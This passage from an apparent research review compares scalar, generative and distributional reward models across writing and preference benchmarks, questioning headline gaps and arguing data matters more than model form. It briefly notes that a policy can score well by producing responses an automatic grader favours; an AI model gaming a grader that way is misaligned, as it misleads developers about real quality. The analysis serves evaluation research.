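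The paper's headline is that scalar reward models average 52.7%, about the same as guessing, while generative reward models that reason first reach 81.8%. But 81.8% is the score of one model, RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5 7B, on the English pairs only. Counting each model once per language gives a smaller gap:

| Kind of model | Models | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 47–63% | 53% |
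| Reward models that reason first | 3 | 50–82% | 65% |
| General language models as judges | 14 | 42–69% | 54% |

The difference between the first two rows is 12 points, not 29, and even that figure is uncertain. One of the four scalar models was built for mathematics, and its English results match another model's exactly in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Another version of RM-R1, the same size but with a different base model, got only 56.8% on the English pairs. Among the general models, those that reason at length did no better than the others.

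Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, such as a fall to 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs. Random guessing on 11 pairs gives scores with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so chance could produce much of this variation.

Later results don't support a general advantage for reasoning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists RRM-7B, another reasoning judge, at 44.7% on WritingPreferenceBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on 526 pairs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B with thinking 63.9%. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's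 score to 57.2% but slightly lowered the other two scores.

Results on other writing tests are mixed on whether scalar or generative models are better. In *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar model from the Skywork-V2 series gets 67.7% on writing and a generative verifier gets 62.4%. *UniCreative* reports 80.7% for its generative judge on a creative-writing benchmark where the best scalar models get about 78%. The choice of texts can affect accuracy by more than either gap. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes an automatic evaluation of stories that was right on 94% of pairs written by language models, but on 54% of pairs with one story by a human and one by a model.

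The benchmarks also differ in how they label preferences. LitBench, which *EnGRICH* (2026) uses with 2,480 comparisons of Reddit stories, relies on upvotes, which depend partly on when a story appeared and who saw it. WritingPreferenceBench avoids this problem, but its filter favours pairs on which experts lean the same way, so it tests shared taste more than contested taste.

### Comparing the families of model

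In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a table that puts scalar, multi-objective, distributional and generative models side by side. It averages six scores: RewardBench 2, the two parts of PPE, JudgeBench, RM-Bench (which tests whether models notice subtle errors despite differences in style) and RMB (which covers helpfulness and harmlessness). These are some of the rows, with an extra column that leaves out RMB:

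| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | RMB | Average of six | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (19 objectives) | 66.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| QRM, 8 billion parameters (quantiles) | 70.7 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Diffusion model's backbone with its original scalar output | 62.9 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Diffusion model | 65.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
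| GPT-4o as judge | 64.9 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (scalar) | 78.2 | 70.6 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 76.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the diffusion output performs best when the data and backbone are the same. The comparison with ArmoRM, which the diffusion model beats by 3.9 points, meets that condition, but the comparison with QRM doesn't, because the QRM version in the table is based on Llama 3.1 and the diffusion model on Llama 3.

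The diffusion model's lead also depends heavily on RMB. Without RMB, QRM leads, and the diffusion model beats its own backbone's scalar output by less than a point. There is some reason to distrust the RMB column, because the diffusion model beats GPT-4o there by 4.2 points but loses to it on RMB's best-of-N questions, 63.8 to 66.1. Many of the other models' figures come from an earlier paper, which may have scored RMB differently.

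The backbone's original output is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. ArmoRM beat it by 5.4 points on the older RewardBench, but here it beats ArmoRM by 2 points. It predicts human votes at least as well as the three models with more elaborate outputs. Its 0.6-point lead over the diffusion model is negligible, and gives no evidence that predicting a distribution helps to predict people's choices.

A reward model can score well on checkable questions and still score poorly on human votes. A 27-billion-parameter version of QRM gets 76.7% on RewardBench 2, well above GPT-4o, but only 52.3% on PPE's human votes.

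### Does the data matter more than the form?

The bottom row is the best evidence that it does. Skywork-Reward-V2 gives each response a single number, and it beats every distributional and generative model in the table by more than 8 points. The version in the table has a different base model from the others, so data may not be the only cause. Malik and colleagues made a closer comparison between two generations of Skywork models, both scalar and both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The older one scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2 and the newer one 84.1%. That 11-point gain is nearly three times the gap between the best and worst outputs on the diffusion model's backbone.

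Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the training data for their diffusion model. It scored 54.6% on RewardBench 2 when trained on 240,000 examples from UltraFeedback, and 63.9% when trained on 284,000 examples from many sources. They acknowledge that their model performs worse than the best scalar models, and point out that industrial reward models are trained on tens of millions of preferences.

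Data may help partly by showing a model what a particular benchmark rewards. Cao and colleagues asked judges to compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement was about which attributes mattered most. The datasets also differ in which attributes they reward. For example, longer answers tend to win in Nectar but lose in the correctness part of PPE. The researchers raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0% by fitting new weights to each dataset's labels, without changing the judges' attribute comparisons.

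These benchmarks arguably barely test what the more flexible models are for. A single score per response is enough to rank valid answers above invalid ones. PPE's human votes cover separate pairs, with one vote each, so they can't show whether preferences are cyclic or whether people disagree about a pair. Better data can also contain less disagreement. The data for Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, was deliberately curated to avoid mixing conflicting preferences.

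Both arguments can be right. For picking correct, relevant and safe answers, the evidence favours putting effort into data. The table contains almost no evidence on contested preferences, and more direct tests only modestly support the flexible models. Distributional models, for instance, detected divisive pairs a little better than chance, while ordinary reward models did no better than guessing.

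A fairer test would train each kind of model on the same data and backbone, have the same people judge every pair among several responses, and collect many votes on each pair. It would then score the predicted vote shares as well as the predicted winners. Even a perfect model would have some error, because a sample of votes varies by chance. With ten votes on a pair whose true split is 70–30, the expected squared error in the predicted share is 0.021.

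### Policies trained on each reward

Developers care most about the policy that a reward model produces, but benchmark accuracy doesn't always predict how good that policy will be. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, mostly with checkable answers, and the results had a 0.87 correlation with scores on RewardBench 2. In reinforcement learning with 17 of the models, those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, as long as they came from the same lineage as the policy being trained. Reward models built from a different base model often failed to improve the policy, even when they had some of the highest scores.

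For the diffusion model, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy with three rewards and had GPT-4.1 grade the results:

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Backbone's scalar output | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model ranks first on both, but only by 0.7 and 1.2 points, and each reward was tested with a single training run. The policy was trained on the average of the diffusion model's samples, so it never used the distribution.

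The larger problem is that the grader, GPT-4.1, favours some kinds of response, and a policy can score well by producing them. Fang and colleagues graded their policies with UltraRM-13b, a reward model that gives each response one "gold" score. Using this score as the standard assumes that every response has a single true value, which is the assumption in dispute. If half of readers love a poem and half hate it, the gold score can't show whether the policy was right to write it. The same circularity can affect benchmark labels. Chen and colleagues criticise Long-form RewardBench because most of its labels come from a language-model judge, so the benchmark may favour similar judges.

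Automatic graders can still expose some failures. Fang and colleagues found that three reward models (Bradley-Terry with vote shares, Bradley-Terry with majority labels, and the plain mean-and-variance model) did about equally well in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, gold scores soon fell for policies trained with the majority-label and mean-and-variance models, but held up better for policies trained with the vote-share model.

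The main exception to automatic grading is a study by Frick and colleagues, who used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on preferences from each of nine reward models. They tested the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The best policy rated 38 points above the original model, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted its policy's rating better than its accuracy on PPE's correctness questions did. Among these strong reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies.

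Nine policies are too few to establish these correlations firmly, and the nine reward models included ArmoRM but no distributional model or generative judge. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which form of model is best. The ratings also come from a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes, so they cannot represent a cycle among the policies.
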